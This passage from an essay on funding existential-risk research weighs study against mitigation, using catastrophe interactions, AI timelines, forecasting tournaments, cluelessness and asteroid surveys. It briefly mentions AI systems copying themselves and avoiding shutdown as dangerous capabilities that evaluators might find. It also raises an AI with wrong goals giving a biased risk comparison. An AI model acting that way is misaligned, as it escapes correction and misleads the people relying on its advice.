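A funder who spends the full break-even share on a study gains nothing from it. To find the best amount, let *r* be the money spent on study, in millions, and let *v*(*r*) be what each remaining dollar is then expected to achieve. With constant returns, a $100 million budget achieves (100 − *r*) × *v*(*r*). One more unit of study makes all the remaining money more effective, but there is one unit less of it. The total is highest when the two effects balance:

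(100 − *r*) × *v*′(*r*) = *v*(*r*)

Here *v*′(*r*) is the increase in *v* from one more unit of study. The funder should therefore pay for study until the last unit of study is expected to add as much as the last unit of mitigation. The same rule holds when returns diminish, but the last unit of mitigation then achieves less than the average unit.

If the foundation has $95 million left, spending another $1 million on study is worthwhile only if it improves the expected results of the remaining money by just over 1 per cent. If other funders with $900 million would use the findings equally well, an improvement of about 0.1 per cent is enough.

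Suppose, in the original example with constant returns, that the study with 80 per cent accuracy costs $5 million and one with 90 per cent accuracy costs $15 million. The larger study is better than no study, because it costs less than its break-even share of 24 per cent. But its expected result is 0.85 × 8.44 = 7.17, compared with 0.95 × 7.68 = 7.30 for the smaller one. The extra $10 million would make the remaining money 9.9 per cent more effective, but it would use up 10.5 per cent of what the foundation would have left after the smaller study.

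A funder can't use this rule to decide whether to begin. The first few hundred thousand dollars may buy only a 60 per cent study, which is worth nothing in the original example, so someone who judged each dollar separately would never start. The funder has to first compare a whole study of sensible size with no study, then use the rule to decide whether to make it larger or smaller.

### Catastrophes that funders can't judge one at a time

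Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government can choose badly among risks if it doesn't compare them, even if specialists in each risk correctly judge whether preventing it is worth the cost.

In the simplest case, two catastrophes will certainly happen, and each will halve people's future consumption. People would give up 40 per cent of their consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them while the other still happens. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent, so each looks worthwhile on its own. But people would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, not 80. Once they have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33 per cent of what they have left, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs, so they should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

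Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *B* be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and *K* the cost, both converted from consumption into welfare. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + *B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub> + …) ÷ ((1 + *K*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 + *K*<sub>2</sub>) × …)

In one example, averting the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting the second or the third has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 each.

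| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. But if it can prevent more than one, the best plan leaves the first out, so a government that began with the catastrophe most worth preventing and then looked for the next would never arrive at that plan.

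They also apply the rule to rough figures for seven real hazards, including a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Preventing each one is worth its cost when considered alone. Which ones society should prevent together depends on risk aversion, which here measures how much more a loss hurts people who are already poorer. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With high risk aversion, it should prevent all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The level of risk aversion is partly a value judgement, so more research on the hazards wouldn't settle which list is right.

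Whether to prevent one hazard depends even more on the others when the hazards kill people. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, estimate that an event killing 5 per cent of people, roughly the share killed by the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a permanent 21 to 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. Paying to prevent such a pandemic could rule out a climate policy that would otherwise be worth its cost.

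This problem hardly affects the foundation, because $100 million is too small a part of the world's consumption to make people noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when projects are small and few. It also works for large projects if people's welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. The problem matters more for a government considering Barrett's $1.8 trillion food stockpile.

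In Martin and Pindyck's main case, a second catastrophe makes people willing to pay more to prevent the first, but extinction risks interact differently. Preventing extinction from one cause achieves less if something else is likely to kill everyone anyway. If risk A has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and an independent risk B has a 50 per cent chance, removing A raises the chance of survival by only 5 percentage points. The effect is modest when the other risks are smaller. If together they come to 20 per cent, removing A achieves a fifth less than it would if A were the only risk.

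People who commission a study of one hazard should therefore ask for its probability, the likely harm, and the cost and effect of each measure, not just a verdict on whether prevention is worth the money, so that all the hazards can be compared together. With seven hazards, a computer can immediately check all 128 possible combinations, but getting the inputs is much harder. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a research summary for general readers, warns that leaving out one major disaster could make the answer badly wrong, but that accounting for every possible disaster may be too difficult.

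Martin and Pindyck suggest repeating the calculation over a range of values for each input to find which inputs change the answer, then studying those. Barrett recommends a similar procedure.

### Preparing for early and late AI

Funders can also divide their money between preparing for a hazard that arrives soon and preparing for one that arrives later, since a plan made for the average date might suit neither case. If transformative AI comes in three years, direct work on safety may be all that helps, whereas thirty years would leave time to study priorities, train people and build institutions.

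Cotton-Barratt compared the value of one more unit of work on each case. He defined "soon" as the 20 years after 2015 and "later" as the 50 years after that. In his first model, work done today doesn't affect how much other people will do, and returns are logarithmic. The value of work for the early case, divided by the value of work for the later one, is the product of three ratios:

- the probability of early arrival, divided by the probability of later arrival
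- how relevant present work would be in the early case, divided by how relevant it would be in the later one
- the total work people will have done by the time AI arrives in the later case, divided by the same total in the early case

He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
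| Relevance of present work, early to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work, later to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Although the researchers thought early arrival much less likely, an extra unit of work on it was worth about three times as much as one on later arrival, because so few people would have time to prepare. On these figures, the early case should get about a third as much total work as the later one, but the researchers expected it to get only a tenth as much.

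His second model makes the opposite assumption about growth. Work attracts more work, so someone who increases the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. The value of working on each case then depends only on how probable the case is and how much work people have already done on it. The researchers' median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work. In this model, work on the early case is therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later one.

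Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that funders should perhaps do more for the early case. The estimates can't support a much stronger conclusion. Combining the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153, though perhaps no single researcher held either combination. He also warned that a different assumption about diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. He suggested more work on estimating these ratios, which would be a small, well-defined piece of priorities research.

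In 2015, Ord suspected that people avoided preparing for early AI because they would look foolish if it didn't come. In 2026, he still thought governments and universities did too little to prepare for early arrival, but he suspected that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against it, and might even be betting on it. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to find out what everyone is working on. A survey of that work might help a foundation choose its next grant more than another forecast would.

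*Broad Timelines* bases its portfolio on how widely the probability of transformative AI arriving is spread over time. Ord illustrates this by dividing a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo into American presidential terms. The forecast gives transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent after that. A funder who planned only for the most likely term would have a nearly two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

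Early and late arrival of AI also call for different work. If AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies, the American president and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, a crash might have removed some of those companies, China might have overtaken the West in making chips, and unemployment might have made voters much more willing to regulate AI. Ord therefore recommends that people who prepare for late arrival rely less on the details of the present situation and consider measures that are politically impossible today.

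Some work helps whether AI comes early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at early AI also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI comes late. It adds that postponing work for the late case has drawbacks. An AI safety community in China, for example, would probably take a long time to build, so that work may have to begin now.

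This suggests that the foundation should use study and mitigation for different cases. Money meant for the early case should go almost entirely to mitigation, since a two-year study would use up most of the time. Money meant for the late case should fund most of the priorities research. The foundation can then use its forecast to help decide how much to put toward each case, without settling on one date.

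### Saving the money and learning later

A patient funder can also invest the money, let it grow and give it away when people know more. The economist Philip Trammell made this case in the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

For AI, investment growth roughly offsets the risk of spending the money too late. If investments earn 5 per cent a year above inflation, $100 million becomes $163 million in ten years. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in every five years, which extends the early part of Ord's forecast, there is a 64 per cent chance that the money will still be useful then. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of $104 million. On these figures, the foundation could wait ten years and benefit from whatever it learned, but only if lowering the risk costs no more then than it does now.

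Nobody knows whether reducing existential risk will become cheaper. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* argues for waiting in other areas, but concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. If other funders do the most useful AI safety work first, as Ord expects, each later dollar will achieve less. Waiting also does nothing to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic in the meantime.

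The decision also depends on what other funders do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest settings, the less patient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one spends nothing, and later they switch roles. The effort is therefore divided over time, even though neither funder divides its own spending at any moment. This result comes entirely from the difference in patience. The model doesn't include learning, so a foundation that expects to know more later needs a separate argument for saving.

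*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on gaining influence over the people who build AI, and it invests the rest. Spending has diminishing returns. The chance that AI goes well follows an S-curve as research and influence accumulate, so extra preparation raises that chance most in the middle of the curve.

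They found that the funder should generally spend between 5 and 35 per cent of its capital each year, compared with the community's actual rate of at most 3 per cent. The highest rate was for a hard safety problem and a median arrival date of 2030. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median of 2040, the rate was about 12 per cent. The best schedule usually did only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only each year's investment growth.

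The funder in this model may also get a warning shortly before AI arrives. With a six-month warning and a tenth of its money still available, it did 36 per cent better than with no warning. This supports keeping a reserve, though Ord expects such late spending to be hasty and blunt.

These numbers depend heavily on guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes only that long. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which the best rate stayed at or below 5 per cent even if AI was expected soon. Saved money can also disappear. More than half of the community's wealth in Cook and Corlouer's estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

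The "research" in the model is research on making AI safe, which is mitigation. The results are about how fast to spend, not what share should go to comparing risks.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

A newer idea is to leave priorities research to AI systems. If they will soon be able to do it better and more cheaply than people, the foundation could spend its money on mitigation now and have them do the research later. Cook and Corlouer suggest something similar, that AI assistants may speed up safety research, but they don't discuss comparing risks.

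Cheaper research would be a weak reason to wait for AI systems. In the original example, the 80 per cent study costs $5 million out of $100 million. If AI systems could do the same study for free, the foundation would save only 5 per cent of its budget. On Ord's forecast, holding back the whole budget for little more than a year would lose as much.

More accurate answers would be a stronger reason to wait. Buying the 80 per cent study now gives an expected result of 7.30, and perfect information at no cost would give 9.20. On Ord's forecast, the foundation could wait about five years for perfect information, or a little over three years for an AI study that was right 90 per cent of the time. But an AI system may not be much more accurate than people on these questions, because nothing written about engineered pandemics records how often one ends civilisation.

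The main objection is that early choices can't wait. Any money the foundation spends before the AI systems are ready has to follow somebody's ranking of the risks, and decisions about how companies build those systems will come before the systems can give advice. Forecasts of faster AI progress don't answer this objection, because if AI researchers arrive sooner, so does the danger from AI. Also, if an AI system's goals were wrong, people would have most reason to doubt its comparison of AI with other risks, and they would have few past catastrophes to check it against.

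The foundation can still postpone questions that may not affect any grant it makes this decade, such as how to share out resources in space or how to compare very different kinds of future minds. It has more reason to pay people now to study questions that affect the next few years' grants, and to collect data that nobody could recover later, like a record of which projects failed and why. It could also keep part of its reserve in case AI systems do produce better comparisons.

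### When a compromise is worse than either choice

Doing some of everything can also be a way to avoid working out the numbers. Sometimes this does little harm. With logarithmic returns, choosing an even split between A and B over the best split of 59 to 41 is equivalent to losing less than 2 per cent of the budget. But if one risk responded ten times as well to money as the other, the best split would be 91 to 9, and an even split would be equivalent to losing about a third of the budget.

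A compromise over the study can be worse than either funding it in full or not funding it at all. Suppose half the foundation's board wants the $5 million study and the other half wants none, so they agree to spend $2.5 million. If that buys only 60 per cent accuracy, the expected result in the original example is 0.975 × 6.4 = 6.24, compared with 7.30 for the full study and 6.40 for no study. The order is the same with logarithmic returns, because the 60 per cent study is then worth only about 1 per cent of the budget but costs 2.5 per cent. The board could have avoided this by asking what the cheaper study might find and how much money it would move in response to each finding.

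## The case for doubting that study can rank the risks

A sceptic could accept every calculation so far and still refuse to pay for a study. Suppose we multiply all the results in the original two-risk example by a million, because so many future lives are at stake. Perfect information is then worth 2.8 million units instead of 2.8, but a study that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth nothing. The sceptic thinks that knowing the true ranking of real existential risks might be enormously valuable, but that no study anyone could run would be accurate enough to improve the foundation's choice.

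In that example, the foundation should act on a finding that favours B only if the study is right more than about 63 per cent of the time. The sceptic therefore disagrees with Rozendal and colleagues mostly about the factual question of how much people can learn by studying these risks.

### Four months of paid argument

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams.

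Nobody can reward forecasters in 2100 for having been right about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good early indicators are hard to find. For questions about dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and scored higher the more accurate those predictions were. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasons.

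The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9 per cent, and the median expert put it at 20 per cent. For extinction, the medians were:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Ord's estimate |
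|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1% | 6% | 1 in 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

Ord's estimates come from his book *The Precipice* (2020). They run to 2120 and cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. But these differences are unlikely to explain why his figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and that neither side materially moved the other. The researchers say this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong, than if they methodically weigh clues about the future. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI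 made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. One said the experts and superforecasters did not exchange views until months had passed, when people were putting in less effort. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics. The experts may also have been unusually worried about existential risk to begin with, since about 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

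In April and May 2023, the institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that change had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

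The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group at 40 per cent. This wider category included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

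Both projects are good evidence that more argument wouldn't settle the question, but weaker evidence against study, because participants mostly argued over existing evidence. Astronomers settled much of the uncertainty about asteroids by counting them, which debate could not have done. The sceptic can reply that there is nothing similar to count for AI or engineered pandemics.

### Whether the disagreement changes the ranking

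People who disagree widely about probabilities can still agree about which risk to work on, which is what the foundation needs to know. For example, both Ord and the superforecasters think AI is more likely to end humanity than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

The superforecasters and Ord disagree about how to rank the other two risks, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent and consider nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause it. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3 per cent, 33 times his figure for nuclear war. His wider definition doesn't obviously explain the difference, since it also counts a nuclear war that leaves survivors who can never rebuild. A foundation that went by the probabilities alone would choose nuclear diplomacy over pandemic defences on the superforecasters'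 figures, and the reverse on Ord's.

Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is about five times as dangerous. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but they don't agree very closely on AI and nuclear war. The superforecasters' order also changes if the foundation cares about catastrophes in general. They gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 2.13 per cent for AI and 1.8 per cent for natural and engineered pathogens together.

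The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of the extra money and researchers. AI also came first on the $50 billion question, except in the survey after the tournament, where the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. They may have thought AI was underfunded at the time but deserved less than nuclear risk overall.

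The sceptic can't easily claim that people are unable to rank the risks when two groups with very different probabilities agree on where the next dollar should go. But their agreement also weakens the case for study, because settling their eightfold disagreement about AI wouldn't change where that dollar goes. A study that settled it would be more useful for deciding how to divide a large budget, or where to spend once AI safety has much more money than it had in 2022.

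### Choosing whom to believe

If the two sides can't persuade each other, their records so far give the foundation little reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known, and finds that superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate.

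Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. An AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the assumption that trends would continue.

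The people who were most accurate on these questions weren't consistently more or less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. So far, then, the foundation has little reason to prefer estimates of extinction risk from people with good forecasting records.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve this problem either. People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts with the best scores, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts, but that top group had only five people. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Their scores may therefore reflect how well they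 know each other's views rather than how well they can predict what will happen in 2100.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Those answers could show that accuracy over eight years is a better guide to long-term judgement than accuracy over two or three. Until then, nobody can settle the question by paying for another round of forecasts.

### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

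A study might do better if it asked more useful questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. In a conditional tree, each branch is one possible outcome of such an event, and the forecaster gives a new probability of extinction for each branch. The interviews led to 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, and rated those that passed a first round in more detail.

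The score for each question is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove. An example from the 2023 project shows how this works. Someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. They give a certain event a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. A common measure of uncertainty about a probability *p* is its entropy:

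*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

Here the uncertainty is 0.811 before the answer and averages 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 afterwards, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

The best question in *Conditional Trees* scored 6.34 per cent. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The best question with an answer by 2030 scored 3.55 per cent. It asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of important freedoms, for example by stopping at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

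We can convert these scores into the language of the two-risk example:

| Accuracy of the study | Uncertainty removed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 65% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 80% | 28% | 17% |

The best question is therefore about as informative as a study that is right 65 per cent of the time, and the best question for 2030 is about as informative as one that is right 61 per cent of the time, which the foundation can't use. This conversion gives the sceptic only rough numbers, because they depend on the foundation's starting probabilities and the questions were about AI alone. A real study could also answer several questions at once.

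In any case, the foundation couldn't answer the two best questions by paying for research. It would have to wait and see whether AI killed large numbers of people or took away their freedoms, and by then the money might have lost much of its value. Other questions are easier to investigate. In the 2023 project, one of the best for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

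Agreeing on when AGI will arrive wouldn't make the two groups agree about the risk either. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, and AI experts' was 2 per cent. When they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave 1 and 6 per cent. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives.

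These results come from very few people. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the individual scores, and the top question for 2030 ranked first partly because of one person's strong opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that any single question is unlikely to remove a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Still, the ninefold improvement is a reason to spend some time choosing questions before paying to have them answered.

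### Cluelessness

The sceptic's doubts so far are about how much evidence people can get. Some philosophers have a deeper worry, called cluelessness, that nobody can weigh the long-run effects of an action even in expectation.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, separates this from a harmless kind of ignorance. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of their day, which may eventually change which people are born. You have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great scientist, so you can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. In the difficult cases, there are good reasons on both sides. A grant for AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI more useful and so speed up a dangerous race. These effects aren't obviously symmetrical, and it isn't clear how to compare them.

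In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and William MacAskill reply that a funder in this position could still do well by paying for research into which actions help the long-run future, or by saving the money until people know more. On this view, being clueless about pandemics and AI is a reason to study them. Bostrom similarly thought that analysis is more valuable when we are uncertain whether an action helps or harms.

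DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that besides being uncertain about the futures we can imagine, we are unaware of many others. An ordinary expected value can't include an outcome that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni therefore uses a version of expected value that allows for such outcomes, and argues that it is too imprecise to determine which of two strategies is better.

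Research and saving are strategies too, so they have the same problem. Suppose the foundation expects a study to reduce risk by 2 units through effects it can foresee. It can say only that the expected value of the effects nobody has thought of lies between −5 and 5. The total is then between −3 and 7, so the foundation can't say whether the study is better than doing nothing. Even private thought may have this problem. The essay *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes a passage in which DiGiovanni imagines someone reflecting on which interventions would survive it. The reflection may change which strategies come to mind later, with effects that the person can't predict.

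The argument depends heavily on how wide the range of unforeseen effects is. If the foundation could narrow it to between −1 and 1, the study would be better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni doubts that our intuitions can account for unknown factors precisely enough to do this. Few major new crucial considerations have been found since 2015, which might mean that few remain, or only that the rest are hard to find.

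DiGiovanni's argument is still disputed, and in August 2026 the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited discussion of critiques of it. One objection is that people should act as if they had precise probabilities even when they can't state them. Another is that DiGiovanni sets too high a standard for a justified preference, because a reason to favour an action can be good even if it doesn't hold under every way of filling in the unknowns.

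Even if DiGiovanni's argument removes one reason for choosing research, it doesn't give the foundation a reason to choose anything else. If the unforeseen effects of a report are too uncertain to weigh, so are those of a vaccine programme or a treaty. A foundation that accepted the argument would have to decide on other grounds, such as a duty to protect people alive now.

### When a free study looks harmful

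Bradley and Steele discuss why people with imprecise probabilities can also have reason to avoid a free study, despite Good's theorem.

Suppose a foundation is considering a project that has exactly a 50 per cent chance of working. If the project works, it reduces risk by 6 units, and if it fails, it raises risk by 2. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 units, so the foundation should fund it. Someone then offers the foundation a free study of whether the project works. The foundation knows only that the study has between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of giving the correct answer, whether or not the project works.

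If the study indicates that the project works, the probability that it does changes from 50 per cent to the study's reliability, which could be anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. If the study indicates that the project fails, the range is the same. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". In both cases, the expected result of funding the project is now between −1.2 and 5.2.

A cautious foundation might judge each option by its lowest expected result. After either finding, it would choose to do nothing, which gives 0, over a project that might give −1.2. Because it can foresee this, it expects 0 if it accepts the study, compared with 2 if it refuses, so it would even pay to avoid the information.

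Bradley and Steele prefer decision rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to, and they don't conclude that the foundation should avoid the study. Under one more permissive rule, the foundation may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in its range. After the study, it could still fund the project, but it could also turn the project down, so it has some reason to worry about seeing the results.

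The foundation can also protect itself by deciding how to respond before it sees the findings. If it always funds the project, it expects 2. If it funds the project only when the study's result is positive, it expects 4*r* − 1, where *r* is the study's reliability. That ranges from −0.6 to 2.6 when *r* is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a cautious board would decide to ignore the study. If earlier work had shown that *r* was between 0.8 and 0.9, following the study would give between 2.2 and 2.6, and the board should use it.

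Studies of existential risk are probably more reliable than the one in this example, since few people think a careful study would be right only one time in ten. But their reliability is very uncertain, and the tournament didn't show how to measure it. Research on their reliability could therefore be worth more than another study of the risks.

### What high background risk does to the value of a study

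The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, raises a different doubt, about the value of mitigation itself. He argues that, under a range of assumptions, a high risk of existential catastrophe makes mitigation less valuable, though many people think the high risk is why prevention is so important.

To see why, suppose that every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1 ÷ *r* centuries on average, including this one. Reducing this century's risk by an amount *d* is therefore worth:

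*d* × *v* ÷ *r*

If existential risk stays at 1 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth 100 centuries of human life, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth one century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, surviving is worth only five centuries, and the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century. Preventing a catastrophe in a very dangerous world probably only postpones it. Bostrom's argument from the next billion years of human life therefore doesn't work if the risk stays at 20 per cent.

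Reducing existential risk now can be very valuable if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but 0.1 per cent in every later one, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds about ten expected centuries. Thorstad calls the idea that risk will fall this way the "time of perils hypothesis" and thinks there is too little support for it.

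*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether the constant risk of extinction is as high as people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent a year, which would give humanity an average of 1,000 more years. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, suggested that this was at least ten times too high, which would give at least 10,000. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average is at least 5,500 years, most of which comes from Ng's lower estimate of the risk.

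If Thorstad is right, a study is worth less to the foundation but should get almost the same share of the budget. If a high background risk makes each unit of risk reduction in the two-risk example worth a twentieth as much, the value of perfect information also falls to a twentieth. The break-even share stays at 30 per cent because the study and the mitigation lose value in the same proportion. Waiting for the results loses slightly more value when the background risk is high, but a risk of 20 per cent a century reduces the value of money held for two years by less than half a per cent.

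The argument matters more to a funder who could also work on poverty. Suppose mitigation is worth 1 unit if the risk stays high and 200 if it soon falls, while the same money spent on poverty is worth 20. The funder should choose mitigation if the chance of the fall is above about 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, mitigation is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 200 = 40.8. Perfect information would raise this to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 56, because the funder would switch to poverty if the risk were going to stay high. The funder could therefore rationally spend up to 27 per cent of its budget to find out for certain whether the danger is temporary.

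But the sceptic's original doubt applies more strongly here than anywhere else. A finding that the danger will last should persuade this funder to switch to work on poverty only if the study would be right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The study would have to predict existential risk over many centuries, and the tournament's forecasters couldn't agree about the risk this century.

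## What past investigations of risks have changed

One way to test the sceptic's doubt is to check whether past investigations of large risks changed anyone's estimates or spending. Astronomers have been counting asteroids for decades, and climate scientists have argued about nuclear winter since 1983. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make. AI has become the largest area of spending for several funders of work on existential risk, although it isn't clear that studying the risk was the reason.

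### Counting asteroids

An impact by an asteroid at least a kilometre wide would devastate the whole world. Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* puts the average gap between such impacts at about half a million years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Before astronomers had located these asteroids, that average was also the best available estimate of the risk over the next hundred years.

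In 1998, NASA agreed with Congress to find at least 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre across, and The Planetary Society's *WISE's near-Earth asteroid survey* reports that it has done so. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) explains that this size was chosen because astronomers thought the thousand or so asteroids this large accounted for 90 per cent of the risk from impacts. Astronomers calculate the orbit of each asteroid they find and check whether it will bring the asteroid into the Earth's path. They can also estimate how many are left, because discoveries become rarer as a survey nears completion.

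Surveys had at one point found just over 700 large asteroids, about 75 per cent of the total. Scientific American later reported around 800, or 80 to 85 per cent, and The Planetary Society gives 911 out of an estimated 981. In 2017, the astronomer Alan Harris noticed a rounding error in his own estimates. Behind the Black's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids* reports that correcting it cut the estimated number still undiscovered from more than 100 to fewer than 40.

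| Large asteroids found | Share of the estimated total | Chance that an undiscovered one hits the Earth within a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Just over 700 | 75% | 1 in 20,000 |
| About 800 | 80–85% | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| 911 | 93% | 1 in 70,000 |
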